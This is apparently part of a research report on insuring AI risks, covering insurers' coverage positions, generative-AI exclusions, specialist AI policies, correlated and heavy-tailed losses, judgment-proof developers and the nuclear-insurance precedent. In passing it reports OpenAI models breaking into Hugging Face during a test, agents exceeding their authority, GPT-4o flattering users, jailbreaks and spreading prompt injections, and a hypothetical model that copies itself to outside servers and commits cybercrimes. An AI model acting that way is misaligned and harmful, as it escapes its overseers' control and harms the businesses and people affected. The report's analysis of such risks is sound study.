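Leung and colleagues mapped insurers' public positions. They listed 55 AI threats, mostly from catalogs that security specialists maintain, and 26 insurance items: 14 products or endorsements with affirmative AI cover, six older lines such as cyber and crime insurance, and six sets of exclusions. Pairing each threat with each item gives 1,430 cells.

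Three people independently coded every cell as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a public position, using product pages, regulatory filings and press reports. They coded a cell affirmative if the insurer's product page named the threat, without seeing the policy, and silent if their only evidence was one press report. If they still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious code. Language models helped to find sources and check consistency, but people made the final decisions.

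Of the 1,430 cells, 461 had a public position, with 243 affirmative (52.7%), 127 silent (27.5%) and 91 excluded (19.7%). The other 969 had none, often because the product was unrelated to the threat.

These numbers measure what insurers say they cover, not what they pay. Leung and colleagues call the affirmative count an upper bound because a study of the actual contracts would confirm fewer cells. The numbers also depend on which items were included. More than half of the 26 are affirmative AI products, and a start-up's policy counts as much as all of standard cyber insurance. Three products (from AIUC, Coalition and Armilla) account for 115 of the 243 affirmative codes. The 52.7% figure is therefore not the chance that a particular firm's insurance would cover an AI loss.

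From the cells, Leung and colleagues derive four tiers of risk:

- **Affirmatively insured.** Several products name these threats, which include hallucination, copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive data, bias and model drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs as real-world data move away from the training data.
- **Silent.** Examples are attacks that run up a firm's bill for AI services, and "shadow AI", the use of AI tools by employees without permission.
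- **Actively excluded.** Most of these codes come from one broad exclusion by the insurer W. R. Berkley and from exclusions in the policies of architects and engineers.
- **Outside conventional insurance.** This tier holds the lethal trifecta, AI-washing and the dependence of many firms on a few foundation models. Only the last, in their view, is a new problem for insurance.

Insurers do not seem to concentrate on the threats with the most reported incidents. In a companion paper, Leung and colleagues compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Model drift had no recorded incidents but seven affirmative codes, while deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three affirmative codes. Drift may be underreported, because a model that slowly loses accuracy rarely makes the news. Drift is also easier to insure, since a buyer and an insurer can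 agree in advance how to measure it.

### What the exclusions remove

The insurance data firm Verisk owns the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers. In July 2025 it filed optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The exclusions took effect on January 1, 2026. Verisk vice president Joseph Lam told Reuters (2025) that businesses had used AI for decades, but that several insurers thought generative AI brought its own risks.

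All three forms amend commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that most businesses carry against claims by outsiders. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's summary of the coverage each form removes.

| Form | Claims it removes when they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
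| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the separate cover for products and completed work |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some privacy and copyright claims. Suppose a toolmaker's chatbot tells a customer to run a saw without its guard, and the customer is hurt. The company's AI-written advertising also accuses a rival of fraud, and the rival sues. CG 40 47 would exclude both claims from the general liability policy, and CG 40 48 would exclude only the rival's. None of the forms would affect a case like Air Canada's, because general liability insurance does not normally cover a customer's purely financial loss. A firm would instead look to errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional and technical mistakes.

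W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) reproduces the definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. On its face, this would extend to a spam filter. CSIS reads the word "alleged" to mean that a defendant could lose its cover simply because the claimant's lawyer mentions AI in the complaint.

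The insurer Hamilton took a middle course. Its wording, quoted in Policyholder Pulse, applies only to generative AI but extends to claims "in any way involving" its use.

Courts may not apply such exclusions as broadly as they are worded. Jones Day, a law firm that advises policyholders, notes that judges require exclusions to be clear and interpret them narrowly, in favor of cover. The *Decision-Makers* article adds that policyholders can argue that a definition wide enough to catch predictive text is ambiguous, and courts resolve ambiguity against the insurer that wrote the policy. These arguments help a policyholder that can afford to litigate, but a small firm with a $60,000 claim may have to accept the insurer's refusal.

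### How many insurers use them

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) provides the best count so far, listing 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, compared with none in mid-2025. These records are regulatory filings, and a single insurer that filed all three ISO forms in 49 states would account for 147 of them. They do not show how many businesses now have an exclusion in their policy.

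In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damages. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the applicants. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Florida, Connecticut and Maryland as the states that approved the most. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed such requests, but one of them, AIG, says it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

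Practitioners disagree about how far the exclusions have spread. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, says in Hinton's (2026) *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the rollout so far as limited and advises firms to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for professional services or electronic data, which insurers can also use against AI claims. Both views could be right if insurers have obtained permission for exclusions but not yet added them to most policies. More exclusions are likely, since Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting forms for AI agents.

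### What affirmative policies cover

| Product | Launched | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | 2018 | A model performs below an agreed level |
| Armilla | April 2025 | A system hallucinates, is inaccurate, underperforms or breaks regulations |
| AIUC | July 2025 | An agent hallucinates, infringes intellectual property or leaks data |
| Testudo | January 2026 | Someone sues a business over its use of generative AI |
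| HSB, part of Munich Re | March 2026 | A small business is liable for an AI-related loss |

Unlike the others, Munich Re's product insures a vendor's guarantee of how well its model will perform. A vendor might promise its customers that a fraud detector will catch 95% of fraudulent payments. If the detector catches only 90%, the vendor owes the customers compensation, and Munich Re reimburses the vendor. Munich Re can price this cover from tests of the model.

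The other policies are closer to ordinary liability insurance. Armilla sells its cover on behalf of insurers including Chaucer, a Lloyd's firm. AIUC requires customers to pass an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Testudo's policy is "claims-made", so it pays for lawsuits filed while the policy is in force. If a chatbot makes a harmful statement in 2026 and the victim sues in 2028, the firm needs a policy in 2028. HSB's public materials are the least specific of the five, and Leung and colleagues code only one of the 55 threats, infringement of intellectual property, as affirmatively covered by HSB.

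Armilla offers cover of up to $25 million and AIUC up to $50 million, which would be enough for most claims against a deployer but not for the developers of the largest models. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was five times that amount.

Affirmative policies have gaps too. Bloomberg Law warns that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If a vendor replaces the model after a firm has declared it, the firm may have no cover for the new version. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model arrives at an answer, so a strict insurer could refuse most claims on that ground. AXA XL's 2024 endorsement covers firms that develop or run their own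 generative models, but not the far more numerous firms that use services such as ChatGPT.

Policies also differ in how well buyers are protected if the insurer fails. In the US, state guaranty funds pay many claims against an insolvent insurer if it was "admitted", meaning licensed in that state. Leung and colleagues found that several AI products come from outside the admitted market, where buyers generally lack this protection. Rosanes reported that, as of August 2026, no admitted product replaced the cover that the generative AI exclusions remove.

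Even so, buyers have a growing choice of affirmative cover. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Cowbell has announced a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents, available from January 1, 2027. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy covers agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, as well as misdirected payments and runaway usage charges. It can also cover claims for bodily injury and property damage, which CG 40 47 excludes from a general liability policy.

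### Claims and disputes so far

Few disputes over AI cover have reached a public ruling. The ISO exclusions have been in effect only since January 2026, and liability claims often take years to arrive. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, US insurance law scholars cited by CSIS, point out that insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies. Leung and colleagues found no published loss history for any affirmative product, and Armilla and AIUC had each been selling liability cover for less than two policy years.

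The largest recent dispute over silent cover concerns social media. Thousands of claimants have sued Meta, alleging that it negligently designed addictive products. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to pay for its defence. The insurers did not need an exclusion for social media addiction to win. Insurers could raise the same objections against a developer facing claims over a chatbot's design. The National Law Review article lists one of them, that harm from the deliberate deployment of AI is not an accidental "occurrence".

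It is also unclear whether cyber policies cover the actions of AI agents that act on their own. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, a review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised firms to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

### Uninsurable, or declined by one insurer

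An exclusion shows only that one insurer does not want a risk on one kind of policy. Leung and colleagues therefore treat exclusions as a market response, not as evidence that a risk fails the conditions of insurability. For example, W. R. Berkley's wording excludes hallucination, but eight products in their study affirmatively cover it.

It can make sense for one insurer to exclude AI risks and another to cover them. A general liability insurer may have 100,000 customers and not know which of them use AI, or for what, while Armilla or AIUC can inspect each system and cap its payment. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the accumulated losses of many policyholders when a foundation model fails. The lack of such a product is much better evidence that private insurers cannot currently carry a risk than one insurer's decision to exclude AI.

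Counting exclusions across lines of insurance can overstate the gaps in a firm's cover, because a firm generally needs only one policy to pay for a given loss. An October 2025 table from the Geneva Association compares 14 types of AI risk with eight lines of corporate insurance. It marks 13 of the 112 cells "available", 9 "limited" and 90 "excluded". CSIS calls the table a map of what is not covered. If each of the 14 risks had full cover under exactly one line, the table would still show 98 cells, or 88%, without cover. CSIS also notes that specialist policies cover patent infringement and that crime policies cover stolen funds.

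### Whether exclusions slow adoption

CSIS argues that, for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. Companies routinely refuse to deal with suppliers that lack the right insurance. In 2012 the US and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports collapsed because nearly all major ports required that insurance. CSIS expects AI exclusions to hurt small deployers most. Developers usually cap their liability by contract, which leaves most of the risk with the deployer, and a small firm has neither the bargaining power to change the contract nor the money to absorb a large loss. Specialist AI insurance would mature in the 2040s if it took as long as cyber insurance did.

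The tanker comparison is weaker than it looks, because ports required that specific cover, whereas a supplier whose policy excludes generative AI still has general liability insurance to show its customers. The exclusions have also been in force too briefly to have had much measurable effect on adoption. CSIS also has an interest, because its research sponsor, Fathom, promotes the licensed verification bodies that the report recommends. CSIS's concern about small firms is better supported, because the *Affirmative AI Insurance* article describes products for them that have barely reached the market.

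One argument for exclusions is that they let insurers charge only the firms that carry the risk. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and 200 of them run customer-facing agents that each have a 0.5% annual chance of causing a $1 million loss. The expected cost is $1 million a year. Under silent cover, the insurer either absorbs this cost or charges all 1,000 firms an extra $1,000, including the 800 that run no such agents. If it excludes the agents and sells separate cover, each of the 200 firms pays $5,000 before expenses and has a reason to consider whether its agent is worth the extra premium. The insurer also knows which risks it has accepted and can set money aside for them.

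Abraham and Sharkey predict that fears about the insurability of AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because a dedicated market will develop as it did for cyber. Demand appears to exist. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% wanted AI cover and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though their answers did not commit them to doing so.

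CSIS accepts much of this argument. It wants regulators to make insurers declare, line by line, whether they cover AI losses, as Lloyd's did for cyber, and it concedes that some would respond with new exclusions. The remaining dispute is mostly about how broad those exclusions should be. An insurer that excludes autonomous agents from a policy is declining a risk it never priced. Wording as broad as W. R. Berkley's can also remove cover for an accountant's ordinary mistake because the figure came from an AI spreadsheet tool, although accountants were paying premiums to insure such mistakes long before generative AI existed.

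## Correlated losses, heavy tails and the limits of private insurance

The argument that catastrophic AI risk is uninsurable combines four premises:

- Losses are correlated, so one failure produces claims from many policyholders at once.
- The maximum loss has no upper bound.
- Nobody can estimate the probability of events that have never happened.
- The firm liable for a catastrophe could not pay for it.

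The first three premises correspond to conditions of insurability, while the fourth affects whether the firm would want cover. A risk may fail one of these tests and pass the other three, so each premise needs to be assessed separately.

### How a small correlation undoes a pool

In the earlier pool of 10,000 policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million loss, independence kept the standard deviation of total claims to about $10 million. If every pair of policyholders has a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always suffer losses together, the standard deviation of the number of claims becomes

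> √(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

where n is the number of policies and p the chance of a loss. With ρ at 0.05, the term in square brackets is about 501, and the standard deviation rises to 223 claims, or $223 million. The expected claims remain $100 million.

At this correlation, selling more policies barely reduces the insurer's risk relative to expected claims. The standard deviation of total claims is 2.43 times their expected value in a pool of 100 policies, 2.23 times in a pool of 10,000 and 2.22 times in a pool of a million. If losses were independent, growing the pool from 100 policies to a million would cut the ratio from about 1 to about 0.01.

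Even a correlation of 0.05 can mean that losses vary greatly from year to year. Suppose all the policyholders use the same foundation model. In 99 years out of 100 the model works normally, and each policyholder has a 0.78% chance of a loss. In the remaining year a fault in the model raises that chance to 23%. The average chance is still 1% and the correlation is 0.05, but the insurer pays about $78 million in a normal year and $2.3 billion in the bad year. The insurer has an 82% chance of going 20 years without a bad year, and during that time it would appear from its records to be overcharging.

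An insurer that holds three standard deviations of capital, at a cost of 10% a year, would have to charge about $19,200 per policy instead of $12,800. A firm worth $2 million would refuse, because it would pay at most about $13,800. Even three standard deviations of capital would not cover the $2.3 billion of claims in the bad year. To hold enough, the insurer would have to charge about $34,600 per policy for cover with an expected cost of $10,000.

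Accumulation risk is the danger that one cause will produce losses under many policies, and insurers' business depends on keeping it low. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the surplus (assets minus liabilities) of US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. He roughly estimates that the limits on all their policies total $30 trillion to $45 trillion. The surplus would therefore cover only 2% to 4% of those limits if every policy paid out in full.

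### Shared points of failure

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply the foundation models for more than 80% of deployments. Three cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) supply roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. An outage at any of these firms could stop thousands of businesses at once. Software built on the models can also be a shared point of failure. Researchers found a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have leaked customers' data.

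Cyber insurers have modeled cloud outages for years, but a foundation model can also keep running while its answers get worse. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. A provider can also retire a model that many businesses rely on, which changes the risk for all of them on the same day.

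Leung and colleagues argue that such failures are harder to insure than hurricanes. A hurricane comes from outside the economy, and its damage increases with wind speed, which insurers can measure. A fault in a foundation model has no obvious scale of severity. They do find that the timing is random, since no policyholder chooses when the model fails, and that providers' published incident reports give some evidence about frequency. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who accepts that insurers might absorb a very large loss from one customer but doubts that they can readily price a provider's mistake that harms many customers at once.

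The closest precedent is an ordinary software fault. On July 19, 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites estimates of US losses in the tens of billions of dollars.

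Insurers paid only a small part of this. The analytics firm Parametrix put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion and expected cyber policies to cover 10% to 20% of them, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. Many cyber policies pay for lost income only after an outage has lasted at least eight hours, and low limits reduced the payments further.

Leung and colleagues write that a serious provider failure that caused widespread losses without significantly disrupting the insurance market would refute their view of foundation-model concentration. CrowdStrike's outage was roughly such a failure in security software, so insurers can evidently survive some shared failures. But it was a favorable case because everyone noticed the fault within hours. If a foundation model starts to misread a certain kind of contract or medical scan, deployers may rely on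 it for months without noticing, and an eight-hour waiting period would not limit the claims.

Losses may be less correlated across policyholders who use different providers and models. Suppose the 10,000 policyholders are split equally among three providers whose failures are unrelated, and the correlation of 0.05 applies only between customers of the same provider. The standard deviation falls from $223 million to $129 million. With ten providers it would be $71 million, still seven times the figure for independent losses. An insurer can spread its risk this way only if it knows which model each customer uses, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that nobody tracks this systematically.

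Deployers can also protect themselves. Most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from a second provider ready to take over, and each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses. Backups work well against outages, which software can detect immediately, but much less well against wrong answers that look right, because the application gets no signal to switch.

### Shared triggers and cascades

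Policyholders that use entirely different systems can still suffer losses together. Suppose an insurer expects courts to hold deployers liable for half of all agent failures, but an appeal court then rules that deployers are liable for every failure. Expected claims double on every policy, and the insurer cannot raise the price of policies it has already sold. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attributes the near-collapse of US liability insurance in the 1980s partly to unforeseen changes in legal doctrine.

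Such changes cost insurers most when a policy covers any harm that occurs during its term, no matter when the victim sues. Trout gives the example of asbestos, which harmed people in the 1950s and 1960s and led to very costly lawsuits decades later. A claims-made policy such as Testudo's reduces this problem because the insurer can change the policy's price or wording every year.

A vulnerability common to many models can also trigger losses for many customers at once. Researchers have demonstrated "universal jailbreaks", inputs that overcome the safeguards of many models. They have also demonstrated prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) that spread from one agent to the next. Dividing customers among several model providers gives little protection against these attacks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that none of them had caused a major loss as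 of July 2026. Developers also replace much of their software every few months, so hidden faults have less time to accumulate than asbestos did.

A new AI model can increase claims without malfunctioning. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers with a similar model could cause losses under cyber policies everywhere, including those held by firms that use no AI. Such models also help defenders. With Mythos, Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser that April, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

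Interacting agents can turn one failure into many. Suppose an agent with a fault passes it to an average of R other agents, each of which does the same. If R is below 1, one initial fault eventually affects an average of

> 1 / (1 − R)

agents, counting the first. That is 2 agents if R is 0.5 and 20 if R is 0.95. If R is above 1, the fault may keep spreading until few agents remain for it to reach. A modest increase in how much agents interact can therefore greatly increase the worst loss, even if initial faults become no more common. Circuit breakers that halt traffic between agents would lower R.

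Some cascades start without an attacker. In early 2023, users prompted Microsoft's Bing Chat to play an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot retrieved those posts in later conversations, which made the character easier to bring out again. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares the possible effects of such cascades among business agents to bank runs and to sudden market crashes caused by trading algorithms. It estimates that no more than 50 people study such failures full time. The evidence for costly cascades consists of experiments, small incidents and analogies, so this part of the correlation premise is the most speculative.

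### A loss with no finite average

A single policyholder's loss can also ruin an insurer if it is large enough. The Pareto distribution is a standard model of heavy tails. It gives the probability that a loss exceeds an amount x as

> P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

where m is the smallest possible loss and the exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. With a minimum of $1 million and an exponent of 1, one event in ten costs more than $10 million, one in 100 costs more than $100 million, and one in 1,000 costs more than $1 billion.

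The contribution of any band of losses to the expected cost per event is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability density, which here is m / x². For a band from a to 10a, this gives

> ∫ x × (m / x²) dx = m × ln 10 ≈ $2.3 million

The starting point a drops out, so every tenfold band adds the same amount.

| Size of loss | Share of events | Contribution to expected cost per event |
|---|---|---|
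| $1 million to $10 million | 90% | $2.3 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | 9% | $2.3 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.9% | $2.3 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 0.09% | $2.3 million |

The bands continue without end, so the expected loss is infinite. No premium would be high enough for an insurer to cover every such loss in full.

Past claims are a poor guide to such a risk. The average loss would typically be about $6 million after 100 events and about $11 million after 10,000, because the larger sample includes rarer and larger losses. Small differences in the exponent also change the expected loss greatly, from $3 million at 1.5 to $11 million at 1.1 and infinity at 1. After 100 events, the estimated exponent would have a standard error of about 0.1, so the insurer could not tell an exponent of 1.1 from an exponent of 1.

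Nobody has enough data to say which exponent, if any, describes AI losses. AIUC compiled rough indices for 2023 to 2025 in which reported incidents doubled each year while usage grew by 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports this decline but warns that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. It also argues that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. If both trends are real, AI losses are becoming harder to insure even though AI systems fail less often per use.

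Policy limits are the main reply to the premise of an unbounded loss. With an exponent of 1 and a limit of L, the insurer's expected payment per event is

> m × [1 + ln(L / m)]

For a $50 million limit, like AIUC's, the expected payment is $4.9 million. With an exponent of 1.1, it would be $4.2 million. A limit therefore makes the expected payment finite and a mistake about the exponent much less expensive.

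An insurer may have to pay out on many policies at once, even if each policy has a limit. For 10,000 policies with $25 million limits, a sublimit of $500,000 per policy on failures that begin with a model provider would reduce the insurer's maximum payout for such a failure from $250 billion to $5 billion. According to Leung and colleagues, Munich Re similarly controls its total exposure under aiSure by limiting each guarantee, charging by volume of use, and receiving regular reports that can reveal a cluster of failures early.

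Many insurers are more cautious. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that they limit cover to tens of millions of dollars and exclude large-scale failures of model providers, and it calls these tools blunt but effective. They cap the insurer's loss, but the policyholder or its victims still bear everything above the limit. Insurers can therefore sell some cover even when the potential loss is unbounded, but that cover is unlikely to compensate everyone after a catastrophe.

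### Estimating what has not happened

Insurers have no claims from a major foundation-model failure, and the technology changes faster than claims arrive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, that length grows eightfold during a one-year policy.

Insurers nevertheless price other rare events without long records. Trout lists physical models of hurricane damage, network models of cyber attacks and catastrophe models of terrorism. Such models divide an event into parts that specialists can estimate separately. Suppose specialists estimate that a provider has a 10% annual chance of releasing a harmful update and a 20% chance of then missing the fault for a week. The chance of a serious event is then 2% a year. If the fault would affect 3,000 of an insurer's 10,000 policyholders, at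 an average cost of $200,000 each, the event would cost $600 million and the expected loss would be $12 million a year. Any of these estimates could be wrong, but insurers can improve each one separately using tests, incident reports and customer records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that nuclear insurers were rating accidents accurately by the 1970s despite having very little data.

When an insurer caps its exposure and holds the full amount as capital, its price can depend more on the cost of that capital than on the exact probability of a loss. Suppose it limits its total payment for the harmful update to $500 million and holds that sum as capital, on which investors want 10%, or $50 million, a year. If experts' estimates of the annual probability range from 0.2% to 2%, expected claims range from $1 million to $10 million. The price before expenses is then between $51 million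 and $60 million, so a tenfold disagreement about the probability changes the price by less than a fifth. An insurer that also covers hurricanes and fires could use the same capital for several risks and charge less, but the same disagreement would then change its price by a larger percentage.

This reply has limits, because the probability estimate could be badly wrong. If the true chance were 20%, expected claims would be $100 million a year and the insurer would lose heavily at either price. Such a mistake is plausible for deliberate attacks, because attackers adapt to defenses. Expert estimates are also weakest for the most extreme scenarios, since there are no smaller versions to test the model on. The premise that nobody can estimate the probability is too strong for provider failures but much more convincing for an AI-assisted biological attack.

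### When the liable firm cannot pay

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is the standard economic analysis of judgment-proof firms, which cannot pay all the damages they owe. Because these firms cannot lose more than they own, they have too little reason to take care, avoid risky activities or buy liability insurance.

Suppose an AI developer has $50 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, for which it would be liable. A $1 billion precaution would cut the chance to 0.5%. The reductions in expected loss are

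> for society: 0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion
>
> for the firm: 0.5% × $50 billion = $0.25 billion

Society gains five times the cost of the precaution, but the firm recovers only a quarter of that cost, so a firm that cares only about its expected wealth will not take the precaution. It would need at least $200 billion at stake to break even.

The same firm would not buy full insurance. An insurer would have to charge at least $10 billion to cover the expected harm, while the firm's own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. Even an insurer with unlimited capital could not sell this policy, because the firm has no reason to pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. Trout explains that this is why economists consider making insurance compulsory. The firm would then pay in advance, through its premium, for harm it could not pay for afterward.

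Compulsory insurance would solve only part of the problem here. Trout estimates that one company could assemble at most about $20 billion of liability cover. Adding that to the firm's own $50 billion would raise the private value of the precaution from $0.25 billion to $0.35 billion, if the insurer noticed the precaution and passed on the whole saving.

However, money that a firm spends on care is money it would otherwise lose to its victims if a disaster bankrupted it, so precautions cost the firm slightly less than they appear to. Shavell noted that this effect matters less when harm is unlikely. In the example, the disaster still happens in 0.5% of cases despite the developer's $1 billion of spending on precautions. The developer would have lost that $1 billion anyway in those cases, so the expected saving is only $5 million.

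Trout cites strong evidence that the judgment-proof effect occurs among firms that risk environmental damage, and notes that compulsory insurance can improve their conduct. He finds the effect less important for leading AI developers. Using company finances from 2025, he examines which firms a $20 billion liability would bankrupt. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on whether their investors were willing to supply more money.

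Those finances are now out of date. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in March 2025, and Reuters reported in September 2026 that it was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Such a company could probably pay a $20 billion judgment. But a valuation is not cash, and it could collapse after the same disaster that produced the lawsuits.

Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share has more influence on how careful they are. He presents this only as an intuition, though it is a reasonable one. He also chose the $20 billion figure because insurers could cover that much. Few if any of these companies could pay in full for $1 trillion of harm, so the premise holds for the largest catastrophes even if it fails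 for smaller ones.

### Where private capacity ends

The four premises support the conclusion that insurers cannot promise full compensation for losses that are large relative to their capital. They do not show that catastrophic AI risk is uninsurable, because insurers can sell limited cover for correlated and poorly understood risks if they control their total exposure and charge enough to cover the cost of the capital they hold. Researchers have tried to determine how large a loss insurers can promise to cover in full.

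| Amount | What it marks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of dollars | A catastrophe, as insurers use the word | *Underwriting the Agent Economy* |
| Low billions | The largest single property and casualty policies, such as those for airlines | Trout |
| About $20 billion | The most cover one company can assemble from several policies | Trout |
| Low tens of billions | A catastrophe that would strain the private market | *Underwriting the Agent Economy* |
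| More than $50 billion | A societal-scale loss, almost uninsurable privately | *Underwriting the Agent Economy* |

The $20 billion figure applies to one policyholder, while the $50 billion threshold applies to the total loss from one event, insured or not. The two figures are also not independent, because Cristian Trout, lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, works at AIUC. The paper describes its threshold as a rule of thumb.

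The threshold is less than 5% of the US insurers' $1.1 trillion surplus, but thousands of separate insurers hold that surplus, each for its own customers, and they also need it for houses, cars and storms. Hurricane Ian cost insurers about $50 billion in 2022 by most estimates, but they had decades of data and tested models to help them decide how much hurricane risk to accept. Better models of AI catastrophes could raise the threshold. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that large companies could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030, if insurers cooperate on data, standards and catastrophe models.

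Insurers must also be willing to sell cover again after paying for a catastrophe. The attacks of September 11, 2001, caused about $56 billion of direct losses in 2026 dollars, including $42 billion of property losses. Insurers then excluded terrorism from many policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their loans, so flights and construction projects stopped, and the federal government had to intervene. Including lost output, the total cost was about $150 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could reduce US output by several trillion dollars over five years through the same mechanism.

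An AI catastrophe could also reduce the value of the investments from which insurers pay claims. AI-related companies have accounted for roughly three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 index of large US companies since ChatGPT appeared. Insurers can sell shares to pay hurricane claims because hurricanes rarely do much damage to the stock market, but after an AI disaster they might have to sell when prices are low.

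### Extinction

Some experts believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Insurance cannot compensate for this outcome because it works by paying people who have suffered a loss, and no insurers or claimants would survive. More accurate risk models and more capital would not change this.

Trout agrees that extinction is uninsurable but argues that insurance against lesser catastrophes could make extinction less likely, because the two risks are correlated. One of his examples is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. An insurer that would have to pay for such crimes would want the developer to secure its test systems, and the same security might stop a more dangerous model from escaping.

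The argument depends on the same precautions reducing both ordinary and catastrophic losses. Filtering harmful requests can reduce ordinary cybercrime but would do little to restrain a model that pursues its own goals. An insurer also has no financial reason to pay for safety research that would matter only in a disaster too large for it to survive, since its losses stop at the policy limit.

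## Mutuals, catastrophe bonds, state backstops and punitive damages

Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to handle AI losses too large for private insurers. In a mutual, the policyholders own the insurer and share its losses. A catastrophe bond passes the risk to investors, and a state backstop passes it to taxpayers. Courts could also use punitive damages, which they award on top of compensation, to make a developer pay for coming close to a catastrophe, though these damages would not cover the losses from an actual one.

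Measured against the six conditions that Leung and colleagues use, these arrangements relax different ones.

| Arrangement | Condition it relaxes | Who pays | Incentive it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry layer, collected after an accident | Assessable probability; bounded maximum loss | Every firm in the industry | Firms watch one another, but each pays only a share of its own accident |
| Cap on liability | Bounded maximum loss | Victims or taxpayers, above the cap | None above the cap |
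| Compulsory insurance | Acceptable price, since buyers cannot refuse | Developers | Good if premiums reflect safety |
| Catastrophe bond | Bounded maximum loss, since investors add capital | Developers every year, investors after a catastrophe | Good if the yearly payment reflects safety |
| State backstop | Bounded maximum loss; acceptable price | Taxpayers, less any fee | Weak unless the fee reflects safety |
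| Punitive damages | None; they work without insurance | The developer, after a near miss | Good if courts estimate the risk well |

### How the US insures nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines the first three arrangements. According to Trout, electric companies largely refused to build reactors before the Act because they could not find affordable insurance. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the scheme works today.

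The law first channels liability to the operator. A reactor's owner pays all the nuclear damages that courts award to the public, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also waive most of its legal defenses. All other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers know which policy will pay and need to hold capital for the accident only once.

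The owner must then show that it can pay the first $500 million of damages at each site. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance and reinsurance companies, sells this cover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor as about $1.1 million, which is 0.22% of the limit.

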